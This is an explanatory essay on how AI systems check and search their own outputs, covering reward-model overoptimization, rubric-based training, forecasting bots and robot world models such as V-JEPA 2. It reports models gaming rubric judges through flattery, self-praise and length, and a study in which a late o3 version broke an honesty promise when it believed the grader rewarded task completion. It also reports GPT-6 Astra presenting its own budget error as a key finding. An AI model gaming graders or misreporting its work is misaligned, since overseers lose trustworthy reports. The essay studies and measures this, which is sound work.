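The second judge does better than the first with 25 candidates, but with 1,000 its choice is no better than an answer picked at random. Someone who tested both on a few hundred ordinary answers would probably prefer the second. The second judge's errors are like the false positives that weak test suites let through, except that here a wrong answer can also outrank the right ones.

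### Overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this kind of decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Having people judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its labels, searched for answers that the proxies scored highly, and measured how the gold score changed.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-N sampling, the curve had the form

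$$R = d\,(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad d=\sqrt{\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}},$$

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved away from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the proxy. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 (numbers chosen only for illustration), the gold score peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to about 150 candidates. By 22,000 candidates it has lost a quarter of its peak value. Reinforcement learning against the proxy gave a curve with a slightly different formula, d(α − β ln d), and a similar shape. Larger proxies trained on more comparisons held out longer.

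The experiment is four years old, and its gold standard was also a model, so the curves describe the gap between two models and only indirectly the gap between a model and human opinion. The pattern has still held up. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work in which widening a beam search guided by noisy scores made reasoning worse.

Their own method is meant to use a verifier without relying on it too much. The model proposes a next step in its reasoning, and two networks rate it. One estimates the chance that the step is correct. The other estimates the chance that a solution continuing from that step will reach the right answer. This second network was trained on how many of ten continuations succeeded on training problems. The software accepts the step with a probability equal to the product of the two estimates.

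A step that only restates the problem might be rated 99% likely to be correct but only 20% likely to lead to a right answer. The software would accept it about 20% of the time, the product of the two estimates. A more useful step, with estimates of 90% and 70%, would be accepted 63% of the time. After at most five proposals, the software has to choose one. It builds several solutions this way and takes the most common final answer. A high score only makes acceptance more likely, so one inflated score can't control the whole search.

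Fadeeva and colleagues report higher average accuracy with fewer tokens than ordinary voting and beam search on problems in mathematics, science, common sense and logic. These problems all have a right answer, though the system can't check it while working, so it is less clear what the results imply for writing an essay.

A partial check can help too. Nolasque, Grey and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Costs Tokens*, gave GPT-5.4 mini 1,000 questions about company reports, each requiring at least two steps of arithmetic. In one system the model answered with a single call, while in the other it planned its searches, wrote one or more candidate answers and submitted them to a program that checked the arithmetic, the sources of the numbers, the units, the company and the period. The program did not have the correct answers, so it could catch a figure from the wrong year but not a correct calculation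 of the wrong quantity.

With the largest budget, the search system with the checker got about 44% of the questions right, and the single call got about 40%. With a budget of only 1,000 tokens, the single call got 18% right and the search system almost none, because planning had used up its tokens. The four-point gain isn't all due to the checker, since the search system also planned and could try several times. The search system still missed more than half the questions, so evidently either the checker passed many wrong answers or the model often never wrote a right one.

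### Rubrics as rewards

So far the judge has only chosen among finished answers or steps. Developers can also use one in training, as they use exact checks for mathematics and code, and Gunjal and colleagues tried this with rubrics. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o wrote between 7 and 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, working from a reference answer. If criterion j has weight wⱼ, and cⱼ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

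$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

An essential criterion had a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3, and avoiding a particular pitfall 0.9. For a question about sudden chest pain, the essential criterion might be to advise calling an ambulance, the important one to ask about other symptoms, and the optional one to explain possible causes. The pitfall might be to suggest waiting until morning. An answer that meets every criterion except asking about other symptoms scores 2.2/2.9, or 0.76. If the only criterion is that the answer matches the known one, the formula gives the reward used for R1-Zero's mathematics.

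In a second version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark. This worked better than adding up fixed weights. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, the algorithm behind R1, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They compared several kinds of reward on 1,000 held-out conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics by physicians:

| Training | HealthBench score |
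|---|---:|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge gives a mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer to compare against | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric alone or a reference answer alone added about eight points, and using both added twelve. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise, did worse than rubrics written for each question. Much of the benefit therefore comes from expert knowledge about the specific question, which somebody has to supply.

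These scores may be somewhat inflated. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers in both training and testing, so some of the gain may come from learning to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini rates highly. GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, doesn't have this problem because the correct answers are known. The relative improvement over the plain 1-to-10 judge there was at most 7%, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

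Many groups have since built on the idea. According to a survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), training with exact rewards for closed problems and rubrics for open ones worked better than using either kind of reward alone. Rubrics have also proved useful in mathematics, where graders can use them to mark down a right answer reached by bad reasoning.

### How models game a rubric

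*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two ways this training can go wrong. The judge may credit an answer with meeting a criterion when it doesn't, a problem that a stronger judge reduces. Or the judge may apply the rubric correctly, but the rubric leaves something out. In the paper's experiments, the trained model beat the original when strong judges used the rubric, but judges of the same class preferred the original when they compared the answers without it. Adding material can help an answer meet more of the criteria while making it longer, less precise and less relevant.

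In the chest-pain example, a model might learn to mention every symptom and cause in every answer. It would miss few criteria, but a frightened reader would have trouble finding the advice to call an ambulance. One could add a criterion for brevity, but no list covers everything that makes an answer good.

Other exploits target the judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and length among them, and describes a testbed in which researchers plant a known bias in the judge to see how a model learns to exploit it. These exploits are harder to spot than cheating on a programming test, which usually leaves a trace in the code, because self-praise in a written answer looks like ordinary text.

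GRPO can reinforce such an exploit quickly. If one answer fools the judge and the others in its group all get the same mark, that answer's advantage is large even if its mark is only slightly higher. The share of answers that fool the judge stayed at 1% in the earlier table, but training against the judge increases it.

To detect reward hacking, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses much the same design as Gao, Schulman and Hilton. Every 20 training steps, the judge used in training and a stronger judge from another model family score the same answers to new questions. If one judge were always too generous by the same amount, its scores would be higher throughout, but they wouldn't rise while the other judge's scores fell. The researchers therefore treat a growing gap as the sign of reward hacking. The stronger judge may have blind spots too, and an exploit that fools both judges would go unnoticed.

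### Models that learn to please the grader

A model can learn an exploit by trial and error without representing the grader. It might also learn the more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and providing that. Both are hard to distinguish from honest effort, because a model that optimizes for the grader's approval behaves the same as one that optimizes for doing the task whenever the grader rewards good work.

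*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model gives more weight to its grader's preferences than to those of its users or developers. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of one model. They trained the first on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one thing and the users or developers prefer the opposite. They trained the second on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy then does what its supposed grader prefers, the model gives more weight to the grader than to the other party.

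Many of the invented preferences were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks in code, so that neither choice was better. The researchers didn't state the preference in a prompt, because a capable model may recognise this as a test. They first tried the method on three models, each trained to please either a grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

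They then applied it to versions of o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. When the conflict was between two parties other than the grader, behaviour changed much less over the run.

In one test, the honesty of a late version of the model depended heavily on what it believed would be rewarded. The model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The late version broke it 87% of the time if the documents had said that the grader rewards completing tasks, and 9% of the time if they had said that the grader rewards honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

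These were unreleased versions of an older model, and the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. But the training was aimed at capabilities, so the tendency can arise as a side effect of ordinary reinforcement learning. When the grader is an exact check, a model usually has to do the task to score well. An essay or a piece of advice can more often score well without being good, and a model that has learned to look for such gaps will find errors in the judge that random sampling would hit only occasionally.

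### Writing and professional work

Models trained with such judges would probably produce work that makes a good first impression but disappoints the people who use it. The evidence on professional work mostly fits this prediction, although models are improving quickly.

The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. People compare each result with the work of a paid professional and decide whether a client would accept it. When the index came out, the best AI agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from July 2026, gives a rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, about twice that of Claude Opus 4.8.

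Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They count this as failure because a manager would have sent back the work on every task.

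In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models can do. Claude Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style, but its chart was cluttered, while the human designer's was clean and simple. Both results contained the expected parts, but GPT-6 Astra didn't recognise that its finding was an artefact, and Claude Fable 5.1 didn't recognise that half of its chart should go. The models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis.

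In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, and again none met the staff standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to grade, so the gap is some evidence that skill at checkable tasks carries over unevenly to other work.

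Hong found that in research tasks, models tended to rely on their first attempt and preferred their own output to better work by people. A model with that preference gains little from writing more drafts, because it is a poor judge of whether any of them is good enough. If a person's draft is among the candidates, the model may well reject the best one.

The finding that no task passed depends partly on which tasks were included. Epoch had already removed one, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably in one try and the staff now partly automate it. Removing the tasks that models can do leaves only the ones they fail. All the work also comes from one small research organisation.

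Prose seems to have a similar weakness. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) finds that leading models overuse several constructions known to slow readers down, including rare word combinations, nouns turned into verbs, and inanimate things as subjects. The effects were smaller in essays than in conversations and differed between models. The judges may be one cause, because a language model doesn't get tired of dense sentences, and a person who quickly compares two answers may mistake density for expertise. This is a guess, but it would explain why the models' prose is hard to read even though it is fluent and nearly free of mistakes.

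Writing consists of symbols just as code and proofs do, so this weakness fits LeCun's explanation from checking better than his explanation from symbols.

### Training on the past to predict the future

No program can check a forecast on the day somebody makes it. The same is true of the work at Epoch, but in forecasting AI systems now compete with the best people. A likely reason is that we eventually learn whether each forecast was right, and we already know this for the old ones.

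A developer can make training data from forecasting questions that have since been settled, such as whether a central bank would cut interest rates in March. The model gets the question and news from before the forecast date, writes a chain of thought, and gives a probability p. The training program looks up what happened and computes a penalty, for instance the Brier score (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

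This penalty rewards honest probabilities. Suppose the evidence supports a 70% chance. A model that answers 70% has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, compared with 0.30 if it answers 100% and 0.25 if it answers 50%. The model gains nothing by sounding more certain than the evidence allows, and the quality of its writing doesn't change the outcome, so this grader is much harder to game than a judge who reads the text.

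A single outcome is a very noisy measure of a forecast's quality, though. If the true chance is 70%, the event fails to happen 30% of the time, and a forecaster who said 60% then scores better than one who said 70%. It takes about 340 such questions before the better forecaster's lead is twice its typical random error. Training can average over thousands of old questions, but the developer has to make sure the model doesn't already know the answers, either from its original training text or from a web page updated after the event.

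The trained model has no outcome to check against when it forecasts a new question, just as R1 has no answer key for a new problem. It therefore can't pick the best of 100 forecasts, but it can average them. If ten forecasts have independent errors of about 10 percentage points each, their average will be off by about 3. Forecasts by the same model tend to share their errors, so averaging helps less in practice.

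### How the forecasting systems have done

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has repeatedly compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The score compares the logarithms of the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened. If an event happens after the professionals gave it 80% and the bots 65%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.65/0.80), or about −21. The bots averaged −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, a clear loss that Metaculus found very unlikely to be due to chance.

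*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots averaged −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in the summer. A gap that small could easily be due to luck (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, but professionals held only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

Wilson also found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the ten best. Adding forecasts helps only if they are reasonably good. We can judge which bots are good from their record on settled questions, but not from what they write about an open one.

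The Metaculus Cup is open to both people and machines. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in the spring, humans took the first two places and a system by the start-up Preseen came third. By late August a bot was leading the summer contest, according to de Neufville (2026) in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. In September, AI systems finished first and second, the first time any had won, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

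A Cup has only about fifty questions. Over that many, the worse of the two forecasters described above would come out ahead about 22% of the time, so the order at the top is weak evidence of who is best. The top places also went to specialised systems. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that a simpler bot, run by Metaculus on Claude Sonnet 4.5, came 33rd in the spring among the 54 participants who answered most of the questions.

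Whether AI systems now forecast as well as the best people is still in dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) compares them with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disagrees in *Not So Fast*, which argues that the benchmark is flawed and that the AI systems rely on prediction-market prices. In its example, the markets reacted to news about the US Federal Reserve although the Fed itself had given no signal. The superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and were right, whereas a system tied to market prices would have followed the markets.

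Both sides have an interest in the answer, or at least a reputation to defend, but the objection is serious. A bot that copies a market price is borrowing the judgement of the people who trade there, and it would do worse on a question without a market. Copying is a weaker explanation for the near-tie with the professionals at Metaculus if the questions there have no close equivalent in the markets, and a contest limited to such questions would help settle this. We also can't tell from these results how much of the bots' skill comes from training on past outcomes and how much from general reasoning and a good search of the news.

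The forecasting results bear on LeCun's claim because they show that a system working through text can predict events about as well as skilled people do, at least where the relevant facts are in the news. They also show that the system can gain from extra computation without an exact check at the time of use, because training on a large amount of late and noisy feedback can take the place of that check.

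The stock of settled forecasting questions is limited. As Good Judgment points out, the questions at Metaculus are all short-term. Thousands of elections and interest-rate decisions have already been settled, but a forecast about 2050 can't be scored until 2050. Advice is even harder to check. If a company follows a model's recommendation and does badly, nobody finds out how it would have done otherwise, so the outcome doesn't show whether the recommendation was good.

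## Robots and irreversible actions: when the outcome lies outside the text

Unlike a forecaster, a robot has to bring about the outcome it predicts. Suppose a household robot has to move a glass from the table to a shelf. The plan "grip the glass, lift it, carry it over, put it down" sounds sensible, but whether it works depends on how wet and how full the glass is, and whether a child runs past at the wrong moment. The plan doesn't contain these facts, so rereading it can't reveal them. A program can check that the robot's hand is empty before it grips the glass, but nobody can be sure whether the glass will slip until the robot tries.

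Physical attempts are also slow, and some are irreversible. A language model can write 300 solutions in parallel and discard 299. A robot that needs a minute per attempt takes five hours to make 300, and it may break the glass in the process. Breaking the glass ends the search, as does accepting a wrong program because it passes weak tests, so the same formula applies. If 1% of attempts succeed and 1% of failed attempts break the glass, the robot has about a 50% chance of succeeding before it breaks the glass, even with unlimited time.

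Retrying helps a more skilful robot, up to a point. Suppose each step of a chore works 90% of the time, fails harmlessly 9% of the time and breaks something 1% of the time. A 20-step chore then succeeds 12% of the time without retries, and 80% of the time if the robot can retry harmless failures without limit. To do better, the robot has to avoid the breakages, for example by predicting what an action will do before taking it.

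### SayCan: a language model's plan and a robot's odds

Google researchers built SayCan, in which a language model planned for a one-armed robot in an office kitchen. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) points out that a language model may suggest using a vacuum cleaner on a spilled drink when there isn't one. SayCan therefore let the model choose only from skills the robot had learned, such as "find a sponge".

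For each skill, the software multiplied two probabilities. The language model estimated how likely the skill was to be the right next step. A second network, trained by reinforcement learning on attempts at the skills, estimated how likely the robot was to complete the skill from its current position.

Suppose someone asks for a sponge and none is in view. The language model might give "pick up the sponge" a probability of 60% and "find a sponge" 30%. If picking one up has a 5% chance of success and finding one has a 90% chance, the products are 0.03 and 0.27, so the robot starts by looking for a sponge. After each skill, the software adds it to the text and scores the whole list of skills again, until the model selects "done".

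Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions. In a mock kitchen, it chose a suitable sequence of skills for 84% of them, and the robot carried out 74%. In a real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the estimates of success, only 67% of the plans were suitable. The difference was largest for 11 instructions that depended on the current state of the robot and the room, where the share of suitable plans fell from 64% to 18%.

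When the researchers added skills for handling drawers, SayCan planned all 21 requests correctly, but the robot completed only a third of them. A better language model can't fix those failures, but it could fix many of the other errors, because SayCan's language model, which is now four years old, caused 65% of them.

SayCan also didn't predict what would happen if a skill failed. A skill with a 90% chance of success gets the same score whether a failure would leave the cup where it was or knock it to the floor.

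### Planning from pictures

SayCan's language model received no images of the kitchen. Current vision-language models take images as well as text, so they can plan directly from images of a scene. *Plan-Bench* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 of them on 699 questions about physical scenes. (This benchmark is unrelated to PlanBench, the one with Blocksworld problems.) The questions cover spatial relations, events over time and multi-step plans, such as how to rearrange objects or follow a route. The table shows the share of correct answers for the five commercial models.

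| Model | Spatial questions | Questions about time | Multi-step planning | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 66.4% | 78.1% | 81.7% | 75.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 69.5% | 78.6% | 63.5% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | 69.5% | 73.0% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.5% | 49.1% | 63.5% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.8% | 57.1% | 43.9% | 46.4% |

Four of the five did worst on the spatial questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's planning score is striking because it slightly outperformed the best classical planner when PDDL files specified where everything was. The two tests differ in many ways, but the contrast suggests that much of the difficulty is in working out the state of the world from the pictures.

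The benchmark didn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, so its scores may understate what the best current models can do. The scores probably overstate how well the plans would work on a robot, because another language model graded them against reference answers written by people, and no robot carried them out.

### A valid plan for the wrong scene

An exact check on a robot's plan is possible if someone first describes the scene formally. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SafeInferCom*, run such a check while the model is still thinking. When the model writes a word such as "wait", the software pauses it, has it write out its current plan separately, and passes the plan to a validator. What happens next depends on the verdict:

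- If the plan is valid, the software stops the model and returns the plan.
- If the plan is legal so far but incomplete, the model carries on.
- If a step breaks a rule, the model gets the error message and continues from there.
- If the same error turns up three times in a row, the software tells the model to rethink its whole approach.

Stopping early is useful because a model can find a valid plan and then replace it with an invalid one. In the elevator domain, this happened in 84% of a 32-billion-parameter model's failed attempts. On chores in VirtualHome, a simulated household, the method raised a 14-billion-parameter model's success rate from 20% to 59%, and to 69% with up to three rounds of attempts.

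Xu and colleagues also demonstrated the system on a real robot arm with blocks. A vision-language model turned a photograph into a PDDL description, and the validator checked plans against that description. If the vision model misses a small block on top of another, the validator will accept a plan that lifts the lower one, and the arm may knock the small block off the table. Xu and colleagues say that their guarantee doesn't cover mistakes in describing the scene, gaps in the formal model, or failures of perception and execution.

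*EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) narrows this gap by checking the robot's movements too. Once the validator accepts a plan, navigation software turns each step into a route on a current map. A program then checks the route against limits learned from recordings of people driving cars or steering robots, such as a minimum clearance of 0.48 metres for a robot on a pavement. The recordings contain only acceptable behaviour, so the researchers altered them to create bad examples, such as one car following another too closely.

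The learned limits can act as a shield, blocking any action whose predicted result would break them. On a driving benchmark, this reduced one model's collisions from 14 to 4. But the limits only approximate what people object to. The limits for pavements rejected just 46% of the altered recordings in the hardest category to detect.

If the robot finds its route blocked, the software adds this fact to the formal description and plans again. The software can therefore use a failed attempt to correct a wrong description, as long as the attempt does no lasting damage.

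The language model in EvoPlan also handles descriptions whose goals and actions use different words. For example, a goal may require something to be "heated" when the only relevant action is "toast". On two sets of tasks with such mismatches, the classical planner Fast Downward solved 44% and 0%, while EvoPlan solved 98 to 100%. When the words matched, Fast Downward did at least as well as EvoPlan.

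### Predicting the result of a click

LeCun's complaint about prediction also applies to agents that act only through software. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said almost none of today's agentic systems can predict the outcome of their actions. Software agents don't have to deal with friction, but they can send an email to the wrong people, pay for the wrong flight or delete the only copy of a file.

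An agent could guard against this by having a language model describe what each possible click would do before choosing one. On a travel site, the model might predict that "Continue" leads to a booking summary and "Pay now" charges the card. Web pages consist largely of text, so this is a favourable case for a language model. Dubois cites experiments by Yixia Li and colleagues in which large enough language models could serve as world models for text environments.

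Predicting the outcome of a click is hard because the page may not show everything that matters. An address such as "team@" could reach five people or five thousand, and the wording on the button would be the same. Irreversible clicks are also rare, so even a good predictor raises many false alarms. Suppose one click in 200 is irreversible, and the predictor flags 90% of those and 2% of the harmless ones. It will give about five warnings per 200 clicks, about four of them false, and will miss one irreversible click in ten. That may be acceptable if a warning only means asking the user.

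A model can make similar predictions about physical actions. *ICPRL* (2026) trains a model to estimate the chance that a proposed action will solve a physical puzzle and to describe what will happen. The system also averages the chance of success over slightly altered versions of the action. Suppose a push at exactly 30 degrees has a 90% chance of working, but only 20% at 29 or 31 degrees. The average over the three angles is 43%, so a push with a 70% chance at all three is safer. The planner uses the numbers, and the description is for researchers to analyse.

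### Predicting a representation instead of words or pixels

LeCun wants to do without words. In his conversation with Manyika, he explained that a language model can give a probability to every possible next word because the vocabulary is finite. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. Most differences between possible frames, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree, are also unpredictable and irrelevant.

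He proposes predicting an abstract representation that leaves such details out. He compares it to the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which predicts the pressure of a gas from its volume, amount and temperature, without using the positions or speeds of individual molecules.

The joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, has two parts that are trained together. An encoder turns an image or video into a list of numbers, and a predictor estimates the numbers for a part it hasn't been given. Training can collapse, which means the encoder turns every image into the same numbers, so the predictor is always right without having learned anything about the images.

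Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained the best-known model of this kind at Meta, with LeCun among the researchers. The training had two stages:

1. **Watching video.** The encoder, with about a billion parameters, learned from more than a million hours of internet video. The software hid patches of each clip, and the predictor had to supply their representations. To prevent collapse, the correct representations came from a second copy of the encoder, which changed only slowly by following an average of the first.
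2. **Learning what actions do.** The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with about 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. Seven numbers gave the position and orientation of the arm's hand and how far its gripper was open. An action was the change in those numbers over a quarter of a second, and the predictor learned to turn the current representation and an action into the next representation.

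The recordings had no labels for the task or for whether the arm had succeeded. The researchers call the resulting world model V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned".

### How V-JEPA 2-AC chooses a movement

The user specifies a goal with a photograph, for example of a cup in the place where it should end up. The software then looks for the actions a₁ to a_T that minimise

$$\big\|\,P(a_1,\dots,a_T;\,s,\,z)-z_{\text{goal}}\,\big\|_1 .$$

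z is the representation of what the camera sees now, s is the position of the arm, P is the representation that the predictor expects after the actions, and z_goal is the representation of the goal photograph. The bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose representations had only three numbers and the goal were (2, 0, 5). An action with the predicted result (1, 0, 4) would be at distance 2 and one with the predicted result (2, 3, 5) at distance 3, so the first would be better. The real representation of a frame has 16 × 16 × 1,408 = 360,448 numbers.

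In the main comparison, the software planned one action at a time:

1. It draws 800 random actions, each moving the hand by at most about 13 centimetres.
2. The predictor computes the expected result of each one, and the software measures its distance from the goal.
3. The software moves the centre of its random draws towards the best actions and narrows their spread.
4. After ten such rounds, the arm carries out the resulting action.
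5. The camera takes a new picture, and the procedure starts again.

This is much like the generate-and-select method that LeCun calls primitive when language models use it, although here each round's results guide the next, as in AlphaEvolve. The more important difference is that each candidate's score comes from a prediction of its physical result. The last step also helps, because a new picture corrects any slightly wrong prediction.

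### Results with two robot arms

Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC on robot arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model trained to imitate recorded robot movements. Octo had trained on more than a million recordings from many robots and then on the full set of arm recordings, only part of which was used to train V-JEPA 2-AC. Each figure in the table comes from 20 trials.

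| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

With only 20 trials, a rate of 65% could easily be off by ten points, but most of the differences are much larger than that.

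The researchers also adapted Cosmos, a model that predicts video, and planned with it in the same way. Cosmos took four minutes to choose an action, and V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes V-JEPA 2-AC as about 15 times faster. V-JEPA 2-AC also evaluated ten times as many actions, so it was about 150 times faster per candidate. In one of the laboratories, Cosmos never succeeded in picking up an object and placing it, while V-JEPA 2-AC did so in 80% of trials with the cup and 50% with the box.

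This is good evidence for LeCun's view that a robot should predict representations instead of pixels, but it doesn't test his view that searching through text is worse, because neither competitor searched through text.

People also did part of the planning. For picking up and placing, they supplied two intermediate photographs, one showing the arm holding the object and the other showing the object near its destination. The system worked towards the first for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the final goal for 4. Without those photographs, planning one step at a time can easily fail, since the hand may first have to move away from where the goal photograph shows it. Planning further ahead is harder because errors build up with each prediction and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially. The researchers also had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked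 well.

### Larger models and longer plans

In January 2026, *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* described the performance of JEPA planning as "promising yet still limited". Later work has addressed some of the limits. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained a series of predictors at Meta, the largest with 8 billion parameters, on recordings from 12 types of robot. The recordings include 6,692 hours of actions, more than 100 times as many as V-JEPA 2-AC was trained on.

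RoboJEPA plans towards a single goal photograph, without intermediate ones, and larger versions of the model succeeded more often on a real robot arm. Models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after grasping an object, whereas smaller ones often opened it by accident and dropped the object. In simulation, only models trained with more than 10²² arithmetic operations could handle objects in tasks that required planning several steps ahead.

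As the researchers used more computation, prediction errors fell along a smooth curve and planning succeeded more often. Supporters of language models have long pointed to similar curves. LeCun's architecture therefore seems to benefit from scale in much the same way as the models he criticises.

Better representations may help as much as size. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) represents a scene as a set of objects instead of a grid of patches. In planning tests with a simulated arm, it succeeded 86.1% of the time, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1, a successor to V-JEPA 2. For placing objects, the rates were 76.7% and 0%.

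A robot can also use these representations without searching. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) uses the frozen encoder in a system that learns actions from demonstrations. The system succeeded in 97.3% of trials on a standard set of tasks, 79.3% when conditions differed from those in training, and 50.9% on tabletop tasks with a humanoid robot.

AMI Labs, LeCun's company, has revealed little so far. Michael Rabbat, a vice-president there and one of the researchers behind V-JEPA 2, said the company is in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report.

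### When a tipped cup looks close to the goal

V-JEPA 2-AC treats a small distance between representations as a sign that the goal is near. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) shows how this can go wrong when some outcomes are irreversible. It examines world models that use three common ways of preventing collapse, in two tests, Cup and Cliff. With all three, planning failed more often when the goal was further away. At forty steps, it failed in 38 to 52% of trials in Cup and 41 to 76% in Cliff, mostly because the agent did something it couldn't undo.

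This happened because the encoders represented tipped cups much like upright ones. The two may look alike apart from the angle, and training doesn't teach the encoder that the angle matters more than, say, a shift of a few centimetres. The planner may then choose a movement that brings the cup close to its destination but knocks it over. Taking a new picture after each movement doesn't help once the cup has fallen.

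Another problem is that the predictors in V-JEPA 2-AC and RoboJEPA give only one outcome for each action, even when several are possible. Suppose a movement leaves a glass at the edge of a shelf, where it falls half the time. A single prediction can't represent both outcomes, so the planner can't weigh the 50% risk of breakage against a slower but safer movement. *From Generation to Simulation* mentions a JEPA variant that predicts a range of outcomes, but says researchers have so far studied it only in theory and in toy experiments.

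These weaknesses show that replacing text with representations doesn't by itself give a planner a reliable check, though they don't show that representations are the wrong medium. Lean either accepts or rejects a proof, whereas the distance to a goal photograph is a learned score, and a search may find actions that score well without making progress toward the goal.

### LeCun, Adam Brown and Dubois

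In their debate, LeCun and the Google physicist Adam Brown disagreed about what more scale will bring. According to The Decoder, Brown compared training a language model to evolution, in which a simple rule applied on an enormous scale produces great complexity. He saw no sign that progress was levelling off. The mathematical proofs of 2026 support his view in mathematics, but they provide little evidence about physical situations like the glass on the table.

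LeCun replied with an argument about data. A large language model may train on 30 trillion words, which would take a person half a million years to read. He estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data, 10¹⁴ bytes, through the eyes alone, at 20 megabytes per second. (At that rate, four years of waking hours would come to about ten times as much, which would strengthen his point.) Yet the child understands gravity and knows that hidden objects still exist, while no robot can clear a dinner table. The comparison is suggestive, but bytes are a crude measure, since most of the child's data nearly repeats what the eyes saw a moment before. A child also acts on the world and sees the results, which neither text nor video allows.

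Dubois tries to resolve the disagreement by arguing that LeCun's criticism confuses a model's interface with its internal representation. His main evidence is OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the state of the whole board from its internal activations with more than 99% accuracy. Llama-2, an ordinary language model, similarly represents places and dates internally.

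These experiments show that predicting tokens can produce a representation of a state. They are weaker evidence about robots, because a list of Othello moves fully determines the board, just as the instructions in the earlier experiment determine the order of the cups. No list of words determines how slippery a particular glass is, so a model without a camera or a sense of touch can't have that information anywhere in its activations.

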